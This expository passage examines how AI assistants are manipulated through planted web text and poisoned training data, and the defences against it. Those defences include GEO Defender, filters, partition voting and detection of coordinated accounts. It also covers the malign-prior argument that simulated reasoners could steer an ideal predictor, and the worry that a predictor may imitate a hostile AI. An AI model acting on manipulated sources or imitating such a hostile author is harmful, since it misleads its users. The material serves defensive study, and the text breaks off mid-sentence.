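The market for such bets is growing. In August 2026 Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, agreed to settle some of its weather markets with data from The Weather Company (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). Kalshi's climate and weather markets were on course for $1.1 billion in annual trading. The Weather Company will also show Kalshi's probabilities in its app and website, where people who never bet will see them.

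### What corrects a language model

Nobody can bet against an assistant's false answer about hot tubs. A person who notices the error can report it or publish a correction, but that takes effort and the benefit goes to other users. A betting market on the weather settles when the temperature is recorded, whereas "Which hot tub is best?" has no settlement date and may never get a final answer.

The developer has a commercial reason to correct errors, since customers may leave if the answers are bad. But customers have to notice the errors first, and Digiday cites a study in which only 8 percent of people double-checked facts in AI search answers. The developer has little reason to look for errors that users don't notice and that barely affect average accuracy.

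The main protection is the amount of independent text that already exists on a subject. This helps explain why planted articles couldn't hide a regulator's penalty against a Chinese seller of stock-market advice. The protection is weaker than a market's in one respect. A wrong price attracts people who profit by correcting it, but a false claim about an obscure supplement doesn't lead anyone to write honest pages about it.

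Forecasts are a partial exception. When a model predicts an event with a clear outcome, the developer can later score the prediction and train the model on the result. This correction comes late, and it depends on the same records that bettors have tried to change. An assistant could also use market prices to benefit from informed traders' work, but it would repeat any distortion those traders had failed to remove.

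### Publishers competing for a ranking

Competition between publishers might supply a correction if a ranking system rewarded better pages. Suppose two publishers each spend $1,000 to reach the top of a ranking. Spending x dollars on quality adds √x points to a page's score, and spending y dollars on tricks adds k√y points, where k measures how well tricks work. A publisher gets the highest score by setting

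y = k²x

If tricks don't work at all, each publisher spends its whole $1,000 on quality. If k = 1, each spends $500 on quality. If k = 3, each spends only $100 on quality and $900 on tricks. Both publishers make the same choice, so their tricks cancel out in the ranking, but readers get two pages that each had $100 spent on quality instead of $1,000.

Competition benefits users when publishers can rank higher only by making pages that users value more. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt study this case in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022). In their model, if all producers make the same kind of content, they spend their potential gains on quality and their expected profit falls to zero. They can keep some profit by specialising in different kinds of content.

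*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can use tricks that attract attention without helping the user. In equilibrium, meaning that no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, content with more tricks also tends to have higher quality. This is because users leave if the tricks annoy them more than the content is worth, so a creator who adds tricks must also raise quality. The paper reports the same correlation in Twitter data. But users can still end up worse off than they would be with random recommendations.

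This correlation makes manipulation hard to penalise, as in Xu, Guo and Xiong's model of product pages. Assistants may weaken the correlation, because people who read a page themselves can leave if it is annoying or empty, but an assistant's user sees only the answer. A publisher then needs only enough substance to meet the assistant's criteria.

Competition also affects which subjects publishers cover. Suppose 70 percent of readers ask about back pain and 30 percent ask about a rare nerve disorder, and two equally good publishers can each cover only one subject. If both write about back pain, each gets half of its readers, or 35 percent of the total. Switching to the nerve disorder would bring in only 30 percent, so both keep writing about back pain.

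In this example, the ranking system can choose the better page on back pain every time and still leave 30 percent of users without a relevant page. In a related result, Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017) that ranking pages strictly by their probable relevance can be a poor policy once publishers rewrite their pages in response, and that users sometimes do better when the ranking includes some randomness. In the two-publisher example, honest competition has left a data void, which a seller of an untested treatment for the nerve disorder could fill with a single page.

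## The argument that an ideal predictor would be manipulated from afar

Planted text works because filters let bad pages through and models can't always tell ten copies of a claim from ten sources. A predictor with unlimited computing power and accurate data would have neither weakness, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that outsiders could still manipulate it. In his argument, the outsiders live in other universes that the predictor computes while weighing possible explanations of its data.

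Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in more detail, along with the main objections and replies. Nobody can build the ideal predictor, so no experiment can test the argument directly. Much of the debate has taken place in blog posts. The *Malign Prior Arguments* page on LessWrong, an online forum, lists ten of them from 2018 to 2025.

### The universal prior

A prior gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight of a string of bits x is the sum over all the programs that print it, including those that go on to print more:

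M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), for every program p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit, the predictor compares the two ways the string could continue:

P(next bit is 0) = M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Suppose the data so far are 0101, and only three programs print a string that begins this way. A 5-bit program repeats 01 forever. One 8-bit program prints 0101 and then endless zeros, and another prints 0101 and then endless ones. Their weights are 8/256, 1/256 and 1/256. The first two continue with 0, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 9/10. If the next bit is 0, the program that printed a 1 drops out and the other two keep their weights. The real sum covers infinitely many programs, but it works the same way.

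Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the data. Under this rule, that program is never ruled out, so M(x) never falls below 2^−1000, however long the string becomes. If an outcome with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of surprise, the predictor's total surprise never exceeds 1,000 bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states more generally that the predictions become accurate after enough observations from any computable source, even if the data are partly random.

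The guarantee limits the total error but not which predictions are wrong. Each time something happens that the predictor had given a 1 percent chance, the total rises by about 6.6 bits, so a limit of 1,000 bits allows 150 such failures. The guarantee would still hold if a government had based its most important decisions on those 150 forecasts.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses two well-known problems with the universal prior. No computer can calculate it, and the length of a program depends on the programming language (formally, on the choice of a universal Turing machine). Both problems have partial answers, since computers can approximate the prior and predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the method eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of language. *A Dilemma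 for Solomonoff Prediction* still concludes that the method does not provide a universal foundation for science or AI. Convergence in the long run also does little to help someone who must make an important decision early on.

### Christiano's argument in steps

1. Short programs can contain whole universes. The universal prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time, so a few lines of code that compute a universe from simple laws can outweigh a longer program that runs quickly.
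2. Some of these universes contain reasoners with goals. Evolution is a fairly simple process that probably occurs in many universes, and over time its more capable products may gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. The reasoners can discover that their own physics is simple and infer that a program containing them has weight in the universal prior. By simulating other universes, they can work out where somebody uses such a predictor to make important decisions.
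4. They arrange for their program to print the same data that the predictor observes. Their program then keeps its weight while programs that predict badly drop out.
5. When a decision they care about comes up, they print whatever will lead the predictor's user to act as they want.

The fourth step depends on the rule a program uses to turn a universe into a string of bits, which people in the debate call an output channel. Mark Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control what this program prints by moving iron.

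The universal prior is a fixed mathematical object, but it includes programs whose output depends on what simulated beings decide, so their decisions help determine its value. Participants in the debate call this influence "acausal" because nothing passes between the universes. Mark Xu's example of a decision worth influencing is which program to write and run next. If a false forecast persuaded people to run a program that served the simulated beings' goals, those beings would gain power in a universe they could never visit.

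The shortest program that prints our data may work by simulating another universe, whose inhabitants have goals of their own. Mark Xu uses an analogy to explain why this is less absurd than it may seem. He imagines an awkward version of the Python programming language in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to call ordinary Python and hand over normal code, which loses any security features that only the awkward language had.

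### Why the reasoners would choose cheap channels

The reasoners can't observe which output rule a program uses, so they have to guess where to act. Simple rules are the best guesses because they carry the most weight. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to set rules, reading a cell near the starting pattern takes less code than reading one in an arbitrary distant spot. Printing the cell's value directly also takes less code than reversing it first. Mark Xu says he would therefore try to control the area near the starting pattern if he lived in the grid.

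Because weight falls so quickly with length, controlling a few simple channels could be enough. Suppose each suitable rule is one bit longer than the last. The simplest five then carry 31/32 of the total weight, or about 97 percent. The reasoners could ignore the rest and favour simple channels that are easy to control or that interfere least with their other plans. They could also use several at once.

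The incentive resembles a seller's in the gain formula, with a whole universe's resources as the prize. A civilisation that controlled a galaxy might try to manipulate the predictor even if it thought success very unlikely, because the attempt would use a negligible share of its resources. But whether the attempt has any effect depends on how the weight of the civilisation's program compares with that of honest programs.

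### How long the programs might be

Mark Xu uses the Game of Life to estimate the length of a program that contains reasoners. Programmers competing to write very short code have written the game in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern able to produce intelligent life would fit in a square of 8 by 8 cells, or 8 bytes, and he allows 2 bytes for the output rule. With the 6-byte version of the game, the total is about 16 bytes. He gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with reasoners.

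He then estimates that it takes a million bytes or more of information to single out the occasion on which somebody uses the predictor, because the data must show that the user relies on the universal prior, in a particular language, for an important decision. Any program that still fits the data must be at least that long. Describing a universe with reasoners would take at most a thousandth of this length, which leaves plenty of room to specify the kind of universe whose inhabitants would care about the decision.

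These figures are very speculative. Nobody has shown that any pattern of 8 by 8 cells leads to intelligent life, and Mark Xu admits that his reasoning about the million bytes may be partly circular. The range of 10 to 1,000 bytes is also very wide in its effect, because a 1,000-byte program gets 2^7920 times less weight than a 10-byte one, and that number has more than 2,000 digits.

He also argues that the reasoners have an advantage over ordinary programs because they can concentrate on the cases that matter to them. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the reasoners' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the reasoners could concentrate their predictions by a factor of a billion to a trillion, which would make up for 30 to 40 bits of extra program length.

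Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest program needs 1,000 bits: 600 for the laws of our universe and 400 to locate the camera whose images it predicts. A rival program needs 700 bits for another universe and 50 for an output rule. If that universe's inhabitants spread their efforts evenly over 2^230 important data streams, specifying ours takes another 230 bits. The rival's total is then 980 bits, and it outweighs the honest program by about a million to one. If they spread their efforts over 2^260 streams instead, the total is 1,010 bits, and the honest program outweighs the rival by about a thousand to one. The argument therefore depends on a difference of a few dozen bits between two program lengths that nobody can estimate to within thousands of bits.

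### Objections and replies

Most of a universe may be beyond its inhabitants' control. Simple output rules might read a cell from the first moment, long before life exists, or read it so often that nobody could set its value in time. Christiano replies, as Mark Xu reports it, that a program that predicts what a person will type without any manipulation faces the same difficulty, because it also has to start reading at a late and seemingly arbitrary moment. The reasoners' rule needs to be simple only compared with other rules that predict equally well. If a channel is fast, the reasoners could work out the whole message first and broadcast it later. If physics makes that impossible, they would have to use the simplest channel they can control, and their program would get correspondingly less weight.

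The amount of computing required may also deter the reasoners. The universal prior doesn't take running time into account, but the reasoners do, because they could use the same computing power for things they value directly. Mark Xu replies that simulating other universes takes a fairly fixed amount of computing, which they could spread over many targets, and that some universes may have far more computing power than others. However, if the decisions depended on very precise details of history, the simulations would have to be extremely accurate and might not be worth running.

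nostalgebraist (2024), a pseudonymous blogger, raises a deeper version of this problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* The reasoners live inside a computer program, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anybody who uses it exactly. At best they can simulate somebody who uses an approximation. That approximation would have to run their own universe as one of its programs, and this inner copy would run more slowly than the original. If it ran a thousand times more slowly, then after a billion years the reasoners would see the predictor reading from the first million years of their history, which they can no longer change.

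The reasoners might avoid the delay by forecasting what the predictor will do instead of waiting for the simulation to reach that point. But nostalgebraist also objects that people who need answers in a reasonable time will use methods that favour fast programs, and a program that has to compute a whole universe first is very slow. The reasoners could therefore influence a prior that nobody uses but have little effect on the methods people do use.

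A commenter on nostalgebraist's post replies that manipulation rarely requires a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals will win its trust without simulating the government. The commenter adds that theorists often learn from idealised cases and correct for the differences afterwards. nostalgebraist answers that some idealisations leave out what matters most, as when someone ignores the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing and makes large errors about the wing. The manipulation argument works only if reasoners can understand a predictor well enough to steer it while using much less computing power than it does, and neither of them shows whether they can.

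Another objection is that a program that predicts correctly for N bits and then starts giving false predictions seems to need extra code for the switch, so a simpler honest program should outweigh it. But in Christiano's argument, the code contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the reasoners who evolve there decide when to lie. A program that simulated our universe would likewise produce every human lie without a line of code about lying. This reply seems correct, but it shows only that lying adds nothing to the program's length, not that the program was short enough to compete in the first place.

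Mark Xu thinks that civilisations trying to influence the same decision are unlikely to cancel each other out, because their universes have such unequal weights. A universe that takes 20 more bits to describe than another has about a millionth of the weight, so the inhabitants of the simplest universe where anyone cares about the decision may face no serious opposition. Different civilisations would probably also care about different decisions.

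Even equal rivals might get around the problem. Mark Xu imagines 100 equally influential universes, each with a 1 percent chance of acting. If they choose independently, there is about a 37 percent chance that exactly one acts and so meets no opposition. They might also reach bargains by predicting one another's behaviour, although they could never communicate. The bargaining idea adds another speculative theory to an argument that already depends on several.

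The predictor's users could try to make themselves harder to target. Mark Xu suggests choosing the programming language according to very precise historical data, so that the reasoners would have to simulate that history before they knew which version of the prior to influence. Users might also agree never to base decisions on the universal prior, so that nobody elsewhere would have a reason to influence it. Both plans could fail against a civilisation with enough computing power, and an agreement would also fail if some users ignored it.

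### Matolcsi's version without the universal prior

David Matolcsi (2024) thinks the universal prior mostly makes the argument harder to follow. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, he imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity must either fight an alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands. The government asks the oracle whether the president will approve of each choice ten years from now.

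On the ordinary evidence, humans would win the war and be glad they fought. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, because the simulator needs to produce only the oracle and what it observes. If some civilisations run millions of these simulations, most oracles in this position are simulated. The simulators probably want to influence real oracles that reason this way. The oracle guesses that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and that they will show their simulated oracles a satisfied president only if humans give in. It therefore predicts approval for giving in, and the humans lose territory.

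Matolcsi blames two features of this procedure. The first is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence about whether they are simulated. A farmer who loses his land knows that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to fool an oracle, but to the oracle he may be only a line of text. Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was to ask for a probability. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, and a real decision affects a billion times as many resources as a simulated one. The oracle puts the chance that the case is real at about one in a million, yet the real decision matters a thousand times more than all the simulated ones together. A government that weighted each case by its importance would act as if its own case were real.

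The two versions have the same structure, but Matolcsi's simulators gain influence by running many copies, while Christiano's reasoners gain it by living in a universe that takes few bits to describe. Matolcsi's version works with a computable oracle, but the oracle must be able to reason about simulations and guess what distant civilisations want. If it couldn't guess what they want, it would have no reason to favour one answer over another. Matolcsi concedes that this probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the medium term, and that there are more ordinary reasons to distrust an oracle.

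A reviewer commenting below Mark Xu's article also argues that the danger extends beyond the universal prior. The reviewer thinks any sufficiently powerful AI is at risk if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses are about its own observations instead of the world as a whole. Such a system has to explain why it receives these particular observations, and "Somebody is simulating me" could be a short explanation. Another commenter doubts that minds like ours would fall for this, because we give far more weight to the people in front of us than to abstract arguments about simulators.

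### Why a critic changed his mind

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought reasoning with the universal prior was correct. On that view, if the prior assigns a high probability to being in a simulation, then perhaps we should too, and nobody has been manipulated. Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* why he now takes the argument more seriously. He calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria.

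An honest program has to describe Predictoria's laws and starting conditions, and also the place where the data are recorded. The universal prior doesn't restrict observations to those made by a brain or a computer. They could come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so the honest program needs extra bits to point to a predictor on an inhabited planet. A program for Adversaria can omit many of those bits, because its inhabitants would choose to simulate only decision-makers. We know that anything making predictions about our universe must be a physical part of it. The universal prior doesn't include this fact, and Wyeth thinks the omission might give manipulators an opportunity.

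Wyeth quotes Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, who suggests that Adversaria could run a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with about as much weight as the real one. That seems doubtful, because it takes about 40 bits to pick out one of a trillion copies. Unless some copies are unusually easy to describe, each would have about a trillionth of the weight that a single simulation would have, so all of them together would have about as much weight as that one simulation.

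Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Adversaria must have simple laws, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care strongly about universes they can never visit, and they may have to coordinate with rivals whose behaviour they cannot compute. Predictoria must be computable, and its predictor must be able to reason about Adversaria. The simulation hypothesis also loses weight over time. Only a few moments in history can be described briefly, so such moments become rarer as history goes on. Each one that passes without interference is evidence against the idea that somebody is waiting to interfere. But the hypothesis loses weight slowly, so the predictions might remain distorted for many years.

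He compares the argument to a case for God, in which a thinking being finds its own existence surprising, concludes that another thinking being must have created it, and tries to please the creator. He now believes that the universal prior would give such reasoning more weight than people should. Overall, he guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and he doesn't know whether the question has any practical importance.

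### Whether the argument applies to trained models

A trained language model uses one set of weights rather than adding up the output of every possible program, and it does too little computation for each token to run a universe from its beginning until life evolved. Hubinger and colleagues expect a predictive model to represent the immediate surroundings of a text's author in some detail and more distant things only roughly, because further detail improves its predictions less and less. Such a model would represent little about other universes.

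Hubinger and colleagues worry more about a problem that doesn't depend on other universes. If a user asks for text that no human could plausibly have written yet, such as a full solution to a very hard research problem, a good predictor may infer that an advanced AI wrote it. The predictor would then write what such an AI would write, and that AI might be hostile. As in Christiano's argument, an agent that the predictor only represents could influence real decisions, even if the agent doesn't exist.

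A small demonstration in their paper shows that the implied author of a text affects what a model writes. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research group, it wrote an introduction claiming to offer a full solution. They tried each prompt only once, and neither answer was hostile.

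Hubinger and colleagues assume that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output as the best available prediction and never to make later predictions easier. This rules out scheming by the predictor itself, but it wouldn't help against Christiano's reasoners or Matolcsi's simulators, who exploit a predictor that is predicting as well as it can. Hubinger and colleagues also want the model to have a fixed, physical idea of its "cameras", the process that collects its data. A model that predicts whatever text arrives next has to consider text that a simulator might supply, while one that predicts what a particular crawl will copy from real websites can ignore the simulator. Nobody yet knows how to check which of these a trained model predicts.

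Limits on computing don't automatically remove the problem. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data. In the version of this "speed prior" that Mark Xu describes, a program's penalty grows with the logarithm of its running time. If each doubling of running time adds one bit, a program that runs for 10^60 steps has a penalty of about 200 bits. That is enough to outweigh an advantage of a few dozen bits, but honest programs that simulate our universe from its beginning would have a similar penalty.

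A strict time limit would exclude such programs. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and that keeps a version of the error guarantee. Another commenter replies that the guarantee covers only the total error. A fast program with goals could predict well for years and save its false predictions for when they mattered. It could also lie about the results of an option the user was unlikely to choose, since nobody would ever check that forecast.

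For a neural network, this would mean that training had produced a reasoner with goals inside the weights. According to Mark Xu, Christiano thinks roughly the same argument applies to networks, because training also favours some kinds of solution over others. Xu also gives Evan Hubinger's argument that even fast programs might be malign, since a fast program can search for and run a second program that nobody selected for speed. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless think pre-training on text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent. Researchers can study whether it does by examining models, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone in the Game of Life wants to influence us.

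### How it compares with planted text

A hot-tub maker and a civilisation in Adversaria would use similar strategies. Both look for the predictor's input that is easiest to influence and concentrate on the few answers worth changing, which can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. Both do best where evidence is scarce, which for the hot-tub maker means in a data void and for the civilisation means before there is enough data to distinguish its program from an honest one.

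A planted page changes the predictor's data, whereas Christiano's reasoners leave the data accurate and offer a rival explanation of them. A seller can query an assistant the next day to see whether the page worked, while the reasoners would never learn whether anyone had acted on their forecasts. Researchers have repeatedly found planted text in assistants' answers, but nobody has found a prediction altered by reasoners in a distant universe. It is hard to say what evidence of that would look like, because a manipulated forecast would look like an ordinary mistake.

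Search companies and developers can remove planted pages. Christiano's reasoners would leave no false data to remove, so the developer would have to change how the predictor weighs its hypotheses.

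## Defences and what each does to the cost of manipulation

Developers, platforms and regulators can make manipulation less profitable by changing one of the terms in the gain formula:

expected gain = r·N·d·v − c − q·F

Defenders have little control over N, the number of answers at stake, or v, the value of each changed answer. But they can lower r, the chance that planted text reaches the predictor, or d, its effect on the answer. They can also raise the actor's cost c or the expected penalty q·F.

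The hypothetical phone case company expected a $500 page to bring in $3,000. A filter that halves r still leaves it a $1,000 profit. The company breaks even only when the filter stops five out of six of the pages that used to get through. If a language model writes the page for $5, the filter has to stop 599 out of 600. Lowering d has the same effect, because the formula multiplies r by d. A filter and a safeguard on the answer that each stop 90 percent of attempts will together stop 99 percent if their failures are unrelated. An expected penalty of $3,000 cancels the gain even if the page costs nothing.

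### Keeping planted text out of training data

An integrity hash protects against someone who buys a lapsed domain and swaps the pictures, but not against content that was false from the start, because a fake preprint gets a valid hash when it is crawled, like any other page.

Source records list where each document came from, when the crawler copied it and, where possible, who posted it. They don't block manipulation by themselves, but once someone discovers a campaign, the developer can find other documents from the same source and leave them out of the next model's training data. Comments are harder to trace because they are recorded under the address of the page they appear on. Copied text often loses any record of where it came from, as happened to much of the Chinese state media text in CulturaX.

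Quality filters measure form more than truth, but a stricter filter forces an actor to publish more. If it let through half as many pages, the actor would need 12,000 comments instead of the 6,000 that Graf and colleagues estimate, which would add $60 at one cent per comment. Checking claims against a reference database tests truth more directly, but it works only on subjects for which somebody maintains one.

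To get past deduplication, an actor has to vary the wording, which a language model can do for almost nothing. In the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues mapped, only 14 percent of the paid articles whose titles they compared had a near-identical title on another account.

### Blocking and screening retrieved pages

A developer can also stop an assistant from using pages the public can write on. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tried this on Co-STORM, one of the deep-research agents they had attacked. They blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions with and without the block.

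The block stopped the attack because the altered pages were on those sites. The agent did not search for replacements, so the average number of pages it used per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The reports' average grade from a language model, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

The paper concludes that blocking degrades the reports, though the measured losses are tiny. The researchers argue that their measures miss much of the damage. The grade mainly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and the measure of variety doesn't fully capture the first-person accounts that forums supply. A more convincing test would be to ask people who were trying to cancel a Comcast contract which version of the report helped them.

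A blocklist also doesn't stop manipulation through sites that aren't on it. Thomas Germain planted his hot-dog article on his own website, and most of the assistants that cited the Chinese network's articles used copies on portals and other sites.

Screening each passage for signs of manipulation is meant to remove planted text while keeping honest pages. One standard method looks for high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds hard to predict, because some earlier attacks relied on garbled strings. The Cornell Tech researchers compared 300 snippets that contained planted text with 300 that didn't. Given one of each, the best of three detectors could tell them apart 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even this required treating low perplexity as the warning sign, because the planted text was easier to predict than what people write on forums. The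 usual filter, which removes high-perplexity text, would therefore have been more likely to discard genuine forum posts than the planted advertising.

A language model might judge the passages better, but the researchers estimated only how many more model calls this would take. Checking the user-generated pages would add 7 to 11 percent, and checking every page would add 33 to 61 percent. A smaller detector trained for the purpose would be cheaper to run, but nobody has the labelled examples to train it on. It would also lag behind new methods and sometimes discard genuine customer praise for a real product.

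The last chance to catch planted text is in the finished report. For each successful attack, the researchers compared the report with one the same agent wrote on the same question without planted text. The average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means identical, because the attack changes only a sentence or two. Two clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80, so a check for unusual reports would miss the attacked ones. Checking whether a recommended business exists might work better. It would catch Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant, but not false claims about a real restaurant.

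### GEO Defender

Some pages are rewritten using only statistics, citations and a confident tone to make a language model more likely to cite them. They contain no false statements or hidden instructions, so fact-checking and perplexity filters miss them. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes GEO Defender, a two-stage defence against such pages.

The first stage lowers r. It adjusts the reranker, a small model that chooses which of the retrieved pages the assistant will read. For each training question, the researchers used an original page, a rewritten version of it and another good page, and trained the reranker to prefer both honest pages to the rewrite. They measured each change against the original reranker:

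shift(page) = log(π_new(page) / π_old(page))

Here π is the page's share of the total ranking weight. If a rewritten page's share falls from 30 to 10 percent, its shift is about −1.1. Training pushes the rewritten page's shift below that of each honest page. Another term keeps the shifts of the two honest pages similar, so the reranker largely preserves the order it had given them.

The second stage lowers d by adding guidance to the assistant's prompt on how to use sources. A language model drafts this guidance by comparing good answers with ones that relied on the rewritten page and ones that ignored useful pages out of excessive caution, then revises it over several rounds. The assistant's weights stay the same, so a company can use the method with a model it doesn't own.

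Li and colleagues built the defence from 36 examples of three rewriting methods. They tested it on 616 examples of seven methods, including four they had not used to build it. Each test gave the system ten pages, one of them rewritten. Across five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 50.3 to 6.2 percent. With a perplexity filter the share was 50.0 percent, and with a fixed warning in the prompt it was 47.0 percent. The answers lost almost no quality with the defence, according to grades from GPT-5.5, itself one of the models tested.

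The results for GPT-5.5 show the contribution of each stage. The last column gives the use of honest pages as a percentage of their use when all ten pages were honest:

| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Its influence on the answer (0 to 100) | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 31.1 | 89.7% |
| Reranker only | 10.1% | 6.6 | 98.8% |
| Guidance only | 10.4% | 5.3 | 78.0% |
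| Both | 5.0% | 3.1 | 86.7% |

Adding the guidance to the reranker halved the remaining attacks but reduced the use of honest pages by 12 percentage points, so a developer might reasonably stop at the first stage.

If the phone case company's expected return fell in proportion to the average result, from $3,000 to about $370, its $500 page would lose money, but a $5 page would still be profitable.

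The main results don't show how often the assistants would have used the original version of the rewritten page. If they would have used it in 30 percent of answers, GEO Defender has cancelled the benefit of rewriting and also removed about four-fifths of the exposure the page would have had without the rewrite. That would deter a manipulator, but it would also penalize a shop that had hired an editor. Li and colleagues define an attack by its malicious purpose, but they accept that optimization and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism", and a reranker has only the text to judge by.

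The seven rewriting methods came from earlier research, so none was designed to beat this defence. A seller who could query the defended assistant would probably keep rewriting until a version worked, an approach that Nimase and colleagues found the most effective in their tests.

### Letting separately trained models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a mathematical limit on the effect of poisoned training data. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each sample's content determines its part, so a sample that an outsider inserts can affect only one model.

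Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for answer A over answer B. At worst, an inserted sample turns one vote for A into a vote for B, which narrows the gap by two. If the top two answers have n₁ and n₂ votes, m inserted samples cannot change the result as long as

m < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

Here the limit is 200. Whatever they contain, 199 inserted samples cannot change the result, and 200 could at most produce a tie.

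The method suits classifiers, which learn from fairly small datasets and choose from a short list of labels. To apply it to a language model with 10 trillion training tokens, a developer would have to train 1,000 models on 10 billion tokens each, fewer than the smallest model in the study by Souly and colleagues received. Every answer would require running all 1,000. If a user asked for a hot tub recommendation, the models would write 1,000 different paragraphs, and there is no obvious way to count those as votes.

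The guarantee also would not cover the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor, let alone the millions of articles that the Pravda network publishes each year. Voting suppresses rare claims whether they are true or false. Four texts about the invented disease bixonimania could reach at most four of the 1,000 models, but the same limit would apply to four papers about a real disease that nobody else has described.

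Li and colleagues mention RobustRAG, an earlier method in which a model answers from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. One planted page among ten then supplies only one of the ten answers. A campaign with copies on six sites could still determine the result, and so could a single page in a data void, if the other nine passages don't answer the question.

### Judging accounts instead of articles

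Tang and colleagues argue that platforms should look for coordination between accounts instead of judging articles one by one. A vendor can quickly change an article's format, but it is harder to hide that its accounts work together. On Bilibili, when an account posted about a lesser-known client, another account typically posted about the same client in 61.5 percent of the same weeks. When the researchers shifted each account's schedule at random, the figure fell to 29.4 percent. One title template for anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. When an article from Bilibili reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, 49 percent of the copies appeared within an hour.

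Acting on these signals would raise c. One Bilibili account placed 915 articles for 44 clients. If the platform removed accounts for promoting several clients, the vendor would need 44 accounts for the same work, each with its own titles and schedule. Removal would also delete everything the account had published, so the vendor would risk hundreds of articles each time it posted another.

Vendors already seem to treat accounts as disposable, however. Of the accounts that joined the network in 2025, 56 percent had published no paid article in the 60 days before the researchers' count. The researchers' rule for identifying accounts would also be too imprecise for automatic removal. It wrongly matched 51 genuine news outlets that carry sponsored articles, and the researchers had to exclude those outlets.

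They recommend that companies running assistants treat a coordinated group's pages as a single source, so that copied claims don't count as independent evidence. They also recommend considering an account's history as well as its host's reputation. Baidu is well placed to do both because it owns Wenxin and Baijiahao. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 network accounts on Baijiahao that had promoted the clients in the first set of test questions, but only 4 of the 391 on Bilibili.

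### Rewarding facts that a page supports

A defence that only punishes manipulation gives sellers no reason to write better pages. Xu and colleagues propose a mechanism that also rewards useful changes. In it, a supplier rewrites its pages to gain visibility through citations at a low cost, and the platform that runs the assistant tries to suppress manipulated citations without suppressing good ones. In each round, the supplier sees the platform's previous defence and rewrites its pages. The platform then compares the old and new versions, works out what the supplier is doing and updates its defence.

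No money changes hands. The reward is a better position among the sources that the assistant reads. A language model counts the facts, n, that the rewrite makes more prominent and that the original page supports. The platform then calculates

score = suspicion − λ·min(c_max, c_n·n)

Suspicion is higher when an edit is large and matches known manipulation patterns. The credit per fact is c_n, the cap on credit is c_max, and λ sets the strength of the reward. The platform puts pages with lower scores first but removes nothing.

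For example, the rewritten earbuds page gives more prominence to battery life, sweat resistance and weight. If its suspicion is 0.4, each fact counts for 0.1, the cap is 0.3 and λ is 1 (all invented values), the three facts reduce its score to 0.1. A rewrite that adds only "industry-leading" stays at 0.4 and ranks lower. A fourth fact would not reduce the score further because of the cap.

Xu and colleagues prove that a small reward benefits users and the platform in a simplified model:

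change in benefit ≈ η·λ·Θ

Here η is the value to users of one more supported fact, and Θ is larger when such facts are easier for the supplier to add. The supplier's own payoff hardly changes. The proof covers only small rewards near a stable point of the game. It assumes that supported facts help users, that adding them doesn't make other edits easier or harder, and that their number is unrelated to how manipulative a page is. In the researchers' data, the correlation between the number of supported facts and manipulativeness was between −0.05 and 0.1, which fits the last assumption.

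They also simulated five rounds of the game on three sets of questions with three assistants. Their main measure adds two fractions. If g₀ is a page's visibility before rewriting, g_a its visibility after rewriting with no defence, and g_d its visibility with the defence, then

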